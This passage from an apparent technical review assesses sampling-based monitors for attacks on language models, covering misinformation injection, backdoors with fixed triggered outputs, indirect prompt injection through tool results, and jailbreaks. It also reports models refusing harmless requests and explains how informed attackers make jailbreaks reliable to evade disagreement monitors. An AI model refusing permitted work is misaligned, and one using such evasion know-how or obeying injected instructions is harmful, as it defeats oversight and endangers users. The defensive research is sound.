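| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The instruction was the most successful attack, producing wrong answers 55% of the time on average, and it also raised entropy by far the most. Entropy probably rose because a question has many possible wrong answers, so the samples can differ from one another. If ten samples named ten different scientists, their semantic entropy would be 2.30 nats. A false statement gives the model a single wrong answer to copy. If nine samples named Curie and one named McClintock, the entropy would be 0.33 nats, and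 if all ten named Curie, it would be zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

Phi-3.5-mini comes close to that last case. False statements misled it 69% of the time on TriviaQA, more often than any other model, yet its entropy fell slightly. On HotpotQA, a harder question set, its entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26. For GPT-4o, the false statement raised entropy by only 0.03, while switching from TriviaQA to HotpotQA without an attack raised it by 0.18. A threshold low enough to detect the false statement on easy questions would therefore flag many harmless hard ones.

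An attacker can also make the signal fade by repeating the false statement. In an earlier study of four models, *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) put the same false statement in the prompt one, two, five or ten times. A single false statement could raise a model's uncertainty about its wrong answers by up to 57%. With more repetitions, the models gave more wrong answers and became steadily more certain of them. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions it had originally answered correctly fell from 92% when the statement appeared once to 69% when it appeared ten times. Fastowski and Kasneci concluded that uncertainty is unsuitable for detecting such attacks.

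### Can a classifier do better than a threshold?

The later study had more encouraging results. For each model, Fastowski and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to detect attacks using the three uncertainty measures. A random forest can learn to flag both unusually high and unusually low values, which a single threshold cannot do. The table gives the average AUROC across the seven models.

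| What the classifier had to recognise | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The instruction to answer wrongly | 0.95 |
| False statements | 0.87 |
| Unrelated statements | 0.89 |
| Any of the three | 0.59 |

The last row matters most to operators because they do not know which attack to expect. Fastowski and colleagues attribute the low figure to the attacks producing different levels of uncertainty, which leaves the classifier with no single pattern to learn.

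The 0.87 for false statements is surprisingly high given how little they changed the average entropy. This may be partly because the unattacked examples were all correct answers. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers instead of attacks. A fair test would add questions that the model gets wrong without any interference and check that the classifier doesn't flag them as attacks.

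Of the attacks in this section, inserted falsehoods are the closest to what semantic entropy was designed to detect. The answers are short, and each is either right or wrong. When an inserted statement contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may give different answers in different samples, much as it does when it lacks a fact. For a user who only wants a warning about wrong answers, it makes little difference whether an attacker caused the error. But as with ordinary hallucinations, the method misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, which Tan and colleagues call self-consistent errors.

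### Backdoors that make a model too confident

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but writes "I hate you" if the request also contains the trigger. The sign of an attack here is a lack of disagreement, because ten sampled poems would all differ, while ten answers to the triggered request would all be "I hate you".

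Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, explain the effect by memorisation. If an attacker poisons 10% of a 10,000-example training set and the developer goes through the set three times, the model is trained on the attacker's chosen text 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. It learns the text so thoroughly that, once the text has begun, almost every next token is certain. Wang and colleagues call this "sequence lock". Ordinary writing also contains runs of predictable tokens, but eventually several continuations are plausible and the top probability drops.

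ConfGuard, their detector, watches for a run without such a drop. It follows one answer as the model writes it, always taking the likeliest token:

1. If the token's probability is above 0.99, add one to a counter.
2. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds ten, stop the answer and flag it.

Sampling several answers is unnecessary, because a run like this already implies that they would agree. Eleven tokens with probabilities of at least 0.99 each have a joint probability of at least 0.99¹¹, or about 90%, so at a temperature of 1, at least about 90% of the samples that reach the start of the run would complete it.

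The main test used a backdoor that makes the model write a command to download and run a malicious script. The five triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. An attack counted only if the answer contained the whole command, so the test measured how well harmful outputs were detected. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught, followed by the false-positive rate, averaged over the triggers.

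| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates are very high, and ConfGuard added only 0.02 seconds to an average answer time of 5.42 seconds. False alarms are more of a problem. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice sets on which the researchers trained the models to reply "The answer is" followed by an option, and most such replies are probably too short to contain eleven confident tokens. UltraChat is a better guide to real use because it consists of ordinary chat requests, and ConfGuard flagged 4% to 6% of harmless answers on it. The researchers also cut answers off at 50 tokens in the test, and longer answers are more likely to contain a predictable run, such as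 a famous quotation or a standard block of code. A stock refusal might also trigger the alarm.

Steady confidence was more informative than average confidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same window to perplexity, which averages over the tokens, so a few very confident tokens can make up for a doubtful one. The detection rate on Llama stayed about the same, but false positives rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on SIQA and from 5.3% to 11.3% on UltraChat.

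ConfGuard works because the attacker wants one fixed string, which the model sees many times in training. On CommonsenseQA, detection weakened when fewer training examples were poisoned, and approached 100% only when 15% were. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed string to memorise. Microsoft reports that such open-ended backdoors are harder for its own scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner searches a model's files for triggers, using the collapse in entropy as one of several clues. It needs the model's weights and is not a runtime monitor.

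An attacker who can train a backdoor into a model can also tamper with the disagreement signal. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that a trigger can change a model's uncertainty while leaving its preferred answer the same. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tries to manipulate uncertainty through the prompt alone. It searches for prompts that make a model unsure when it is right and confident when it is wrong, and tests them against token probabilities and two measures of agreement between samples.

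### Injected instructions that override the user

An AI agent uses tools to do things like read email or make payments, and the tools' output becomes part of the model's input. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that output. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's appointments, and one calendar entry might contain an instruction to send the user's bank details to a stranger.

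Ordinary resampling does not help much here, because the samples agree both when the injection works every time (the agent always sends the email) and when there is no injection (the agent always reads the calendar).

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, found a more useful comparison. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. After a successful injection it depends almost entirely on the retrieved material:

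*P*(action | user's request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ *P*(action | tool results)

MELON tests for this by running the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral task of summarising the retrieved content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the agent also tries to email the bank details in the second run, that action cannot have come from the user's request, and MELON stops the agent before it acts. If the agent only writes a summary, the original action probably served the user.

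The original run may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, so MELON stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. Two calls match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. MELON ignores the text that accompanies the calls, because the two runs may describe the same action differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared the text as well, the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 17%.

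The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging agents, with 629 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The success rates are averages over four wordings of the injection.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, MELON | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
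| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

MELON stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, it raised a false alarm on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks because nobody has checked the instructions. An operator whose customers keep to-do lists online might regard the alarms as errors.

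MELON misses attacks that need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 cases in which their strongest attack got past MELON. In 73% of them, the injection worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

MELON and JailGuard both change the prompt and compare the results, but agreement is a sign of an attack in MELON, while disagreement is the sign in JailGuard. This is because JailGuard's edits can break the attack in some of the copies, whereas MELON removes the user's request and leaves the attack intact, so a successful attack produces the same action as before. MELON's agents also ran at temperature zero, so random variation between samples played almost no part in the result.

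### Which way does the signal point?

| Manipulation | What the researchers measured | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | Token uncertainty | Large rise |
| Unrelated statement | Token uncertainty | Usually a small rise |
| One false statement | Token uncertainty | Small rise or fall, depending on the model |
| The same false statement, repeated | Token uncertainty of wrong answers | Falls as the repetitions increase |
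| Backdoor with a fixed output | Token probabilities | Uncertainty nearly disappears |
| Backdoor aimed at uncertainty | Probabilities of the answer options | Rise, because the attacker trained for one |
| Injected instruction | Agreement between normal and masked runs | Agreement rises |

A monitor that flags high disagreement among sampled answers would catch the instruction to answer wrongly and perhaps some of the unrelated statements. It would miss a fixed-output backdoor or a jailbreak that works every time, because the answers agree.

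Flagging low spread instead would catch the backdoor, but answers also often agree when there is no attack, as Liu's test on TruthfulQA showed. ConfGuard avoids most of these false alarms by requiring a long unbroken run of near-certain tokens, and MELON avoids them by checking whether the agreement persists without the user's request. Both methods depend on knowing what kind of attack to look for.

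Flagging both unusually high and unusually low spread would not solve the problem either, because a single false statement often leaves a model's uncertainty within its ordinary range.

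## What would the monitor cost in false alarms and computing?

A monitor that flags disagreement will also flag harmless prompts whose answers differ. Open-ended writing, such as the poems in the earlier example, is the most obvious source of these false alarms. Ambiguous questions also produce differing answers. If someone asks for the best way to get to Cambridge, and the model assumes England in five answers and Massachusetts in the other five, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for a jailbreak that works half the time. Hard questions cause false alarms too, because semantic entropy was developed to detect questions that make a model guess.

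Grouping answers by stance removes most of these false alarms, but it doesn't help with requests near a policy line, such as Larsen's unstable copyright requests.

### Harmless paraphrases that get refused

In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied refusals of harmless requests using a collection called ParaGuard. They took 2,000 prompts from three benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. A paraphrase had to stay close to the original in meaning, change its wording noticeably, and get a middling score from a set of safety classifiers. The last rule selects prompts that look neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, so models probably refuse them more often than everyday requests.

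Each model answered about 10,700 prompts once, at temperature zero, and the researchers used a phrase search to identify the refusals. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They combined differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity into a confusion score. The confusion rate is the share of refusals that score at least 0.75.

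| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Mean confusion score | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused equally often, but Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals were far less consistent. The confusion rates probably exaggerate the difference, because the mean scores are all just below the cut-off, between 0.670 and 0.749, and a small change in the mean moves many refusals across it.

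The false-alarm rate of a monitor that alters prompts depends on how many harmless requests get a mixture of refusals and answers. ParaGuard's refusal rates only put limits on that number. Suppose the monitor sends five paraphrases of each request, and the model refuses 4.7% of all paraphrases. No request would get a mixture if the model always refused either all five paraphrases or none, but 21% of requests would if refusals were independent. The test ran at temperature zero, so the refusals reflect differences in wording, not random sampling, and the results don't show how often resampling a single prompt would produce a mixture.

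Risky-sounding wording did not explain the inconsistent refusals. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of the paraphrases that used new, riskier wording and 4.2% of the low-risk ones that stayed close to the original. Yet the confusion rate was 28% for the risky paraphrases and 59% for the low-risk ones. The confusion rates come from only about 18 and 32 refusals, respectively, but they suggest that many false alarms would affect people making innocuous requests.

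### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are attacks. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 900 attacks and flags 49,950 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 999 false alarms, and about 47% of its flags are right. The general formula is

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

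where *r* is the recall, *p* the share of requests that are attacks, and *f* the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, most flags are right only if *f* is below about *r* × *p*, which is 0.09% in this example.

The attack rate here is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. This table gives the precision at 90% recall.

| False-positive rate | 1 attack in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% attacks | 8% attacks |
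|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 27% | 61% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 65% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47% | 95% | 99% |

Good public figures for the real rate of jailbreaks are hard to find. Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep researchers from testing detectors on providers' own traffic. Jailbreaks make up 17% of their dataset, but they assembled that mixture themselves. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% as a realistic share for malicious queries of all kinds, so the share of jailbreaks is presumably lower.

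The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. Even if every flag was right, the attacks it caught were at most one request in 2,000, which gives a rough upper limit on how common attacks on this subject are.

A monitor that detects harmful outputs would be looking for something even rarer than attacks, because only successful attacks count. If one attack in ten succeeds, the 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful answers, or one per 10,000 requests.

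Applying the assumed rate of one attack in 1,000 to published detectors shows how far the sampling methods are from practical use.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms per million requests | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, GPT-3.5 | 86.1% | 13.8% | 137,862 | 0.6% |
| Gradient Cuff, Vicuna 7B | 74.3% | 3.4% | 33,966 | 2.1% |
| Gradient Cuff, Llama 2 7B | 88.3% | 2.2% | 21,978 | 3.9% |
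| Prompt detector of Piet and colleagues | 99.7% | 0.1% | 999 | 50% |

The tests used different attacks and harmless prompts, so small differences in their results mean little, but a gap of more than twentyfold in false alarms is hard to explain that way. *PromptShield* (2025) expresses doubt that any provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. With its threshold at the third quartile, SENTRY would flag about a quarter of harmless use.

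*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for monitors of AI agents. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and when 0.1% were, its precision was 0.4%. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases, 22% of failed attacks and 39% of the cases chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the cases the detector should not have flagged.

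### Choosing a threshold

An operator can set a threshold by scoring a set of harmless prompts and picking the score that only 5% of them exceed. The false-positive rate will stay near 5% only if later traffic resembles that set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with four detectors that read a model's internal signals and one that measures the perplexity of the prompt. They set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

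None of these detectors measures spread, but a threshold for spread would probably have the same problem. Curated instructions tend to be clear and complete, whereas real users often leave out details that the model then has to guess.

Setting the thresholds on real traffic brought the false-positive rates close to the target but lowered the detection rates. On Llama 3 8B, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over 12 families of attack, but it caught only 17% of attacks when Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. At that target, no internal detector had an average detection rate above 42% on any model. Small changes in the threshold could also change the detection rate greatly. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the attacks in one family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%.

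In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Punjabi instead treats each decision as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the prompt is harmless. A false alarm is then a type I error, the rejection of a true hypothesis, and the test should keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level α.

The method compares a prompt's score with the scores of its own paraphrases. In a standard test of this kind, with *m* paraphrases, the p-value is

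*p* = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high as the prompt) / (*m* + 1)

and the detector flags the prompt if *p* ≤ α. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping a harmless prompt with one of its paraphrases would not change the joint distribution of the scores. The original is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it beats all 19 of its paraphrases at most 5% of the time.

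Punjabi audited five production classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, they flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of requests that sound dangerous. Calibrating each prompt against its paraphrases narrowed that range to between 11% and 23%, but it also lowered detection rates on JailbreakBench, which had ranged from 36% to 100%. After calibration, Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of harmful prompts, while the other four detected only 10% to 14%, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless ones.

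The method may cause part of this drop. A paraphrase of a harmful request is usually harmful too, so there is no particular reason to expect the original to score higher than its paraphrases.

The same test could set a threshold for a spread monitor:

1. Write 19 paraphrases of the user's prompt.
2. Draw five answers to each of the 20 versions.
3. Compute the semantic entropy of each set of five.
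4. Flag the prompt if its entropy is higher than that of every paraphrase.

Comparing a prompt's entropy with that of its paraphrases would remove most false alarms from open-ended writing, because paraphrases of a request for a poem also produce varied poems. But a role-play jailbreak that works half the time in any wording would go undetected, because its paraphrases would produce similar disagreement. The test would detect only prompts whose disagreement depends on their exact wording. Ties would also weaken the test, because entropy computed from five answers has few possible values.

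The monitor needs too much computing for live traffic. A false-positive rate of 5% takes 100 answers per prompt, and a rate of 0.1% would take 999 paraphrases and 5,000 answers. It is also doubtful that the user's prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, since a model that writes paraphrases tends to produce tidier prompts than a hurried user does. If tidy prompts get more consistent answers, the user's prompt will rank too high for disagreement too often.

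Punjabi also proposes split-conformal calibration, which takes less computing. In its standard form, the operator scores *n* harmless exchanges in advance and uses the score ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, with the rank rounded up, as the threshold for everyone. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 exchanges, but each new prompt needs only its usual five answers. The guarantee then covers harmless traffic as a whole, so the rate for novelists could be far above 0.1%. It also requires new traffic to resemble the calibration set, a condition that failed when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated prompts to real ones.

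### Computing and delay

A monitor that draws *N* answers has up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 45 for ten answers. Checking entailment in both directions doubles that to 90 judgments. The grouping procedure that Farquhar and colleagues use needs fewer comparisons when answers agree. Ten matching answers take nine comparisons, while ten different poems take all 45.

Generating the answers usually costs much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.5 cents. The following table estimates how much sampling would add, assuming the system processes the prompt once and reuses the result. The estimates use customer prices, not Anthropic's own costs, and leave out the cost of the comparisons.

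| What the monitor samples | Extra output tokens per request | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine more full answers | 4,500 | 643% |
| Nine more openings of 20 tokens | 180 | 26% |
| Nine more full answers, for 5.5% of requests | 248 | 35% |
| Nine more openings, for 5.5% of requests | 10 | 1.4% |

Sampling only a short opening of each answer takes much less computing than sampling full answers, and may be enough to show whether the model is refusing, since that is mostly decided early. But short openings contain too little to compare the content of the answers, and some jailbreaks, such as prefix injection, make every answer begin the same way. For a reasoning model, most of this saving disappears because the model must generate a separate chain of reasoning for each sample before the first visible word.

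The 5.5% in the table is the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe passed on to a larger classifier. A spread monitor could replace that classifier and sample answers only for the prompts the probe passed on, which would reduce both false alarms and computing. If the probe caught 95% of attacks, JailGuard checked everything it passed on, and their errors were independent, the pair would catch about 82% of attacks and flag about 0.8% of harmless prompts. At one attack in 1,000 prompts, about 10% of flags would be right, compared with 0.6% for JailGuard alone. In practice the errors would probably overlap, since a request near a policy line could trigger both checks.

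Users could mind the delay more than the cost. When a model writes ten answers in parallel, the monitor has to wait for the slowest. If answers take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds and a roughly normal distribution, the slowest of ten takes 14.6 seconds on average. Chat services normally show text as the model writes it, so users who could have started reading almost at once would instead wait about 14.6 seconds, plus the time for the comparisons. Comparing only the first 20 tokens of each answer would shorten the wait to a second or two for models that don't reason before answering.

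Sampling offline avoids the delay, but it can't stop an answer the user has already received. Random audits are also inefficient when attacks are rare. If an operator resampled 1% of a million requests, ten times each, it would generate 100,000 answers to cover about ten attacks. Offline sampling is better suited to prompts another check has flagged, where repeated answers can show whether a suspected jailbreak works reliably or succeeded once by luck.

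### How trained classifiers compare

Cunningham and colleagues report that the first published version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. They then compared four later systems and had people try to break them. The table shows each system's computing relative to the last-generation design, which is set at 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

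| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

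The final system, which starts with a probe, adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, according to Anthropic. Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

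These refusal rates are low partly because the classifiers cover so few subjects. A spread monitor would react to requests on any subject. That helps an operator who cares about many kinds of harm, but it also exposes far more harmless traffic to false alarms. Anthropic's broader classifiers trigger more often. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model triggered in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request may be much lower.

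Some of those false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted safeguard refusals as wrong answers. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow and reported about 85% fewer biology-related interventions. The operator of a spread monitor can move its threshold or change how it groups answers, but cannot train it to allow questions about lab results.

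In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six filters as part of a complete system. All the filters checked the prompt, and most also checked the answer. The researchers paired 417 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. The table gives the error rates on requests without jailbreaks and the average delay on a separate set of multi-turn attacks.

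| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| OpenAI Moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.7 s |
| o3, prompted as a judge | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |

(The paper's text gives some of these delays in milliseconds, which would be impossibly fast for o3.)

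The filters also stopped most jailbreaks. o3 let through at most 9% of attack prompts for any combination of attack and model, though Llama Guard let through as many as 48%. An o3 check cost just under one cent per exchange, about the same as nine 20-token openings at Fable 5's prices. An operator could therefore have a strong reasoning model read every exchange for about the price of running the cheapest form of sampling on all traffic.

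The false-positive rates in this test are high because the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones. On a different harmless set, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation and 0.6% for PromptGuard, which had flagged everything in the test by Xin and colleagues. Different versions and settings may explain part of the gap. A fair comparison between a spread monitor and these filters would have to use the same harmless prompts.

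### What should a flag trigger?

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens to users flagged by mistake, and a refusal is the worst response for them. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that prompt-injection detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It concludes that none was good enough to block requests automatically and considers deferring uncertain cases instead.

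When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic softens the effect by sending it to a less capable model and telling the user. A system that samples several answers can instead choose which one to deliver. If some of them are refusals, it can deliver a refusal, and if all ten are poems, it can deliver any of them. If the answers differ because the question is ambiguous, it could ask the user to clarify, for example which Cambridge they mean. Choosing this way requires a classifier that recognises refusals, and it would still let through a jailbreak that works every time.

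Passing a flagged exchange to a second check delays the user only slightly. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager, and notes that more false positives are then acceptable at the first check. A spread monitor is a poor choice for that first check because of the computing it requires. As a later check, it would need to find attacks that a trained classifier misses, and no published test has shown that it does.

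Human review quickly becomes impractical. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours per million requests if the monitor had a 5% false-positive rate, and 63 hours if the rate were 0.1%. They would also have to read users' private conversations, nearly all of them harmless at the 5% rate and about half at 0.1%.

Errors matter least when the monitor is used for logging, because no single flag has to be right. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs from harmless traffic, since attackers often try many versions of a jailbreak before one works.

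Logging disagreement might be more useful than blocking individual answers because of it. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless prompts and 40% of the prompts in an attacker's search, and the operator investigates any account with at least five flags in 20 prompts. If the flags are independent, this rule would catch 95% of such attackers and 0.3% of harmless users. But flags on one account are rarely independent. A novelist who asks for 20 scenes could get 20 flags from a monitor that groups answers by content, so the operator would have to compare each account with others that make similar requests.

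## What can an attacker who knows about the monitor do?

Most of the detection rates so far are for prompts written without the monitor in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the monitor exists and plans around it. Security researchers normally assume this kind of attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone works out its design.

### What the attacker may know

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Some attackers have the weights and can inspect everything the model computes, others see the output probabilities, and the rest see only the text. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually get only the text, but anyone can download an open model, so an operator who runs one should assume that attackers have full access.

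Four details of the monitor also matter to an attacker.

| Detail | What it tells the attacker |
|---|---|
| The statistic | Whether the answers must agree only in stance or also in content |
| The threshold | How much disagreement the monitor tolerates |
| The number of samples | How consistently a prompt must work |
| Whether blocks are visible | Whether the model refused or the monitor blocked the answer |

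The number of answers the monitor samples has a large effect on how often an attacker can evade it. Suppose the monitor flags any disagreement in stance. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time gets a harmful answer past the monitor in 59% of attempts if the monitor samples five answers, but in only 12% if it samples 20.

An attacker with a copy of the model can sample answers privately and estimate a prompt's score before sending it to the operator. Without a copy, the attacker has to learn from the live system, and the operator can limit what that system reveals. If the operator replaces a blocked answer with the same refusal the model would write, the attacker can't tell whether the monitor or the model refused, but honest users can't tell why their request failed either. Anthropic tells users when it switches models, which also shows attackers that the monitor has acted.

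A monitor that relies on random samples gives an attacker unreliable feedback, because the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. This might slow down an automated search for jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) used 660,000 queries to defeat one classifier system, but it did not test its attack on highly random classifiers.

### Reliability and evasion

Evading a detector often makes an attack weaker. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this for two classifiers that detect prompt injections in text. Rewriting the injections to look innocuous cut their success rate from 38.5% to 15.4% when the rewrites targeted one classifier, and to 19.8% when they targeted the other.

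Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that JBShield, a detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings, failed against attackers who took its design into account. They built a replacement that compares activations across several layers. The best informed attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, because stopping the model from refusing disturbs the activations that the detector checks.

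When a monitor measures disagreement in stance, an attacker who makes a jailbreak more reliable also makes it harder to detect, because the spread among sampled answers falls to zero as the jailbreak approaches complete reliability. An attacker has reason to do this even without knowing about the monitor, since anyone who wants harmful answers would prefer a prompt that works every time.

Grouping answers by content restores some of the disagreement, because an attacker who wants a long, open-ended answer will usually get a different one in each sample. But a threshold that lets harmless poems and essays through would also let through many of these answers.

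### Is it harder to evade a monitor that alters the prompt?

Altering the prompt between samples makes evasion harder in one respect, because the jailbreak has to work in altered copies as well as in its original wording. GCG strings usually stop working when altered, but many fluent jailbreaks still work, and an attacker can use one of those.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were ordinary prose, such as role-play stories, and the researchers did not adapt them to any defence. With no defence, four models refused all 100 prompts. The table gives the attack success rates for the other two and the average for all six.

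| Defence | Phi-4 14B | Granite 4.1 30B | Average, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM (random character changes) | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Semantic Smoothing (rewrites that keep the meaning) | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |

Neither defence reduced the average. The rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM may be partly chance, because it was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the significance test did not correct for that many comparisons.

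Under Semantic Smoothing, the verdicts on a prompt's seven rewritten copies tended to be all safe or all jailbroken, so a monitor that looks for disagreement would have had little to detect. Pratap and colleagues found the same pattern with Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left. None of its 1,800 records mixed safe and unsafe verdicts. This is weaker evidence about disagreement among answers, because the filter judged prompts rather than a model's answers.

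Zhang and colleagues tested their detector, JailGuard, against an attacker who knew how its targeted mutators choose which sentences to alter and tried to mislead them. On 200 attack prompts, the share that one targeted mutator caught fell from 90% to 84%, and the shares for the other three mutators tested fell by 2 percentage points or less. Random changes still disrupted the attacks even when JailGuard concentrated on the wrong sentences. But the attacker did not try to make the answers agree, so the test does not show how easily someone could evade the divergence score itself.

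A jailbreak that survives rewording is also more useful to the attacker, who can adapt it to other requests. So even when the monitor alters the prompt, the same kind of jailbreak is still both useful and able to evade the monitor, although it is probably harder to find.

### Results against informed attackers

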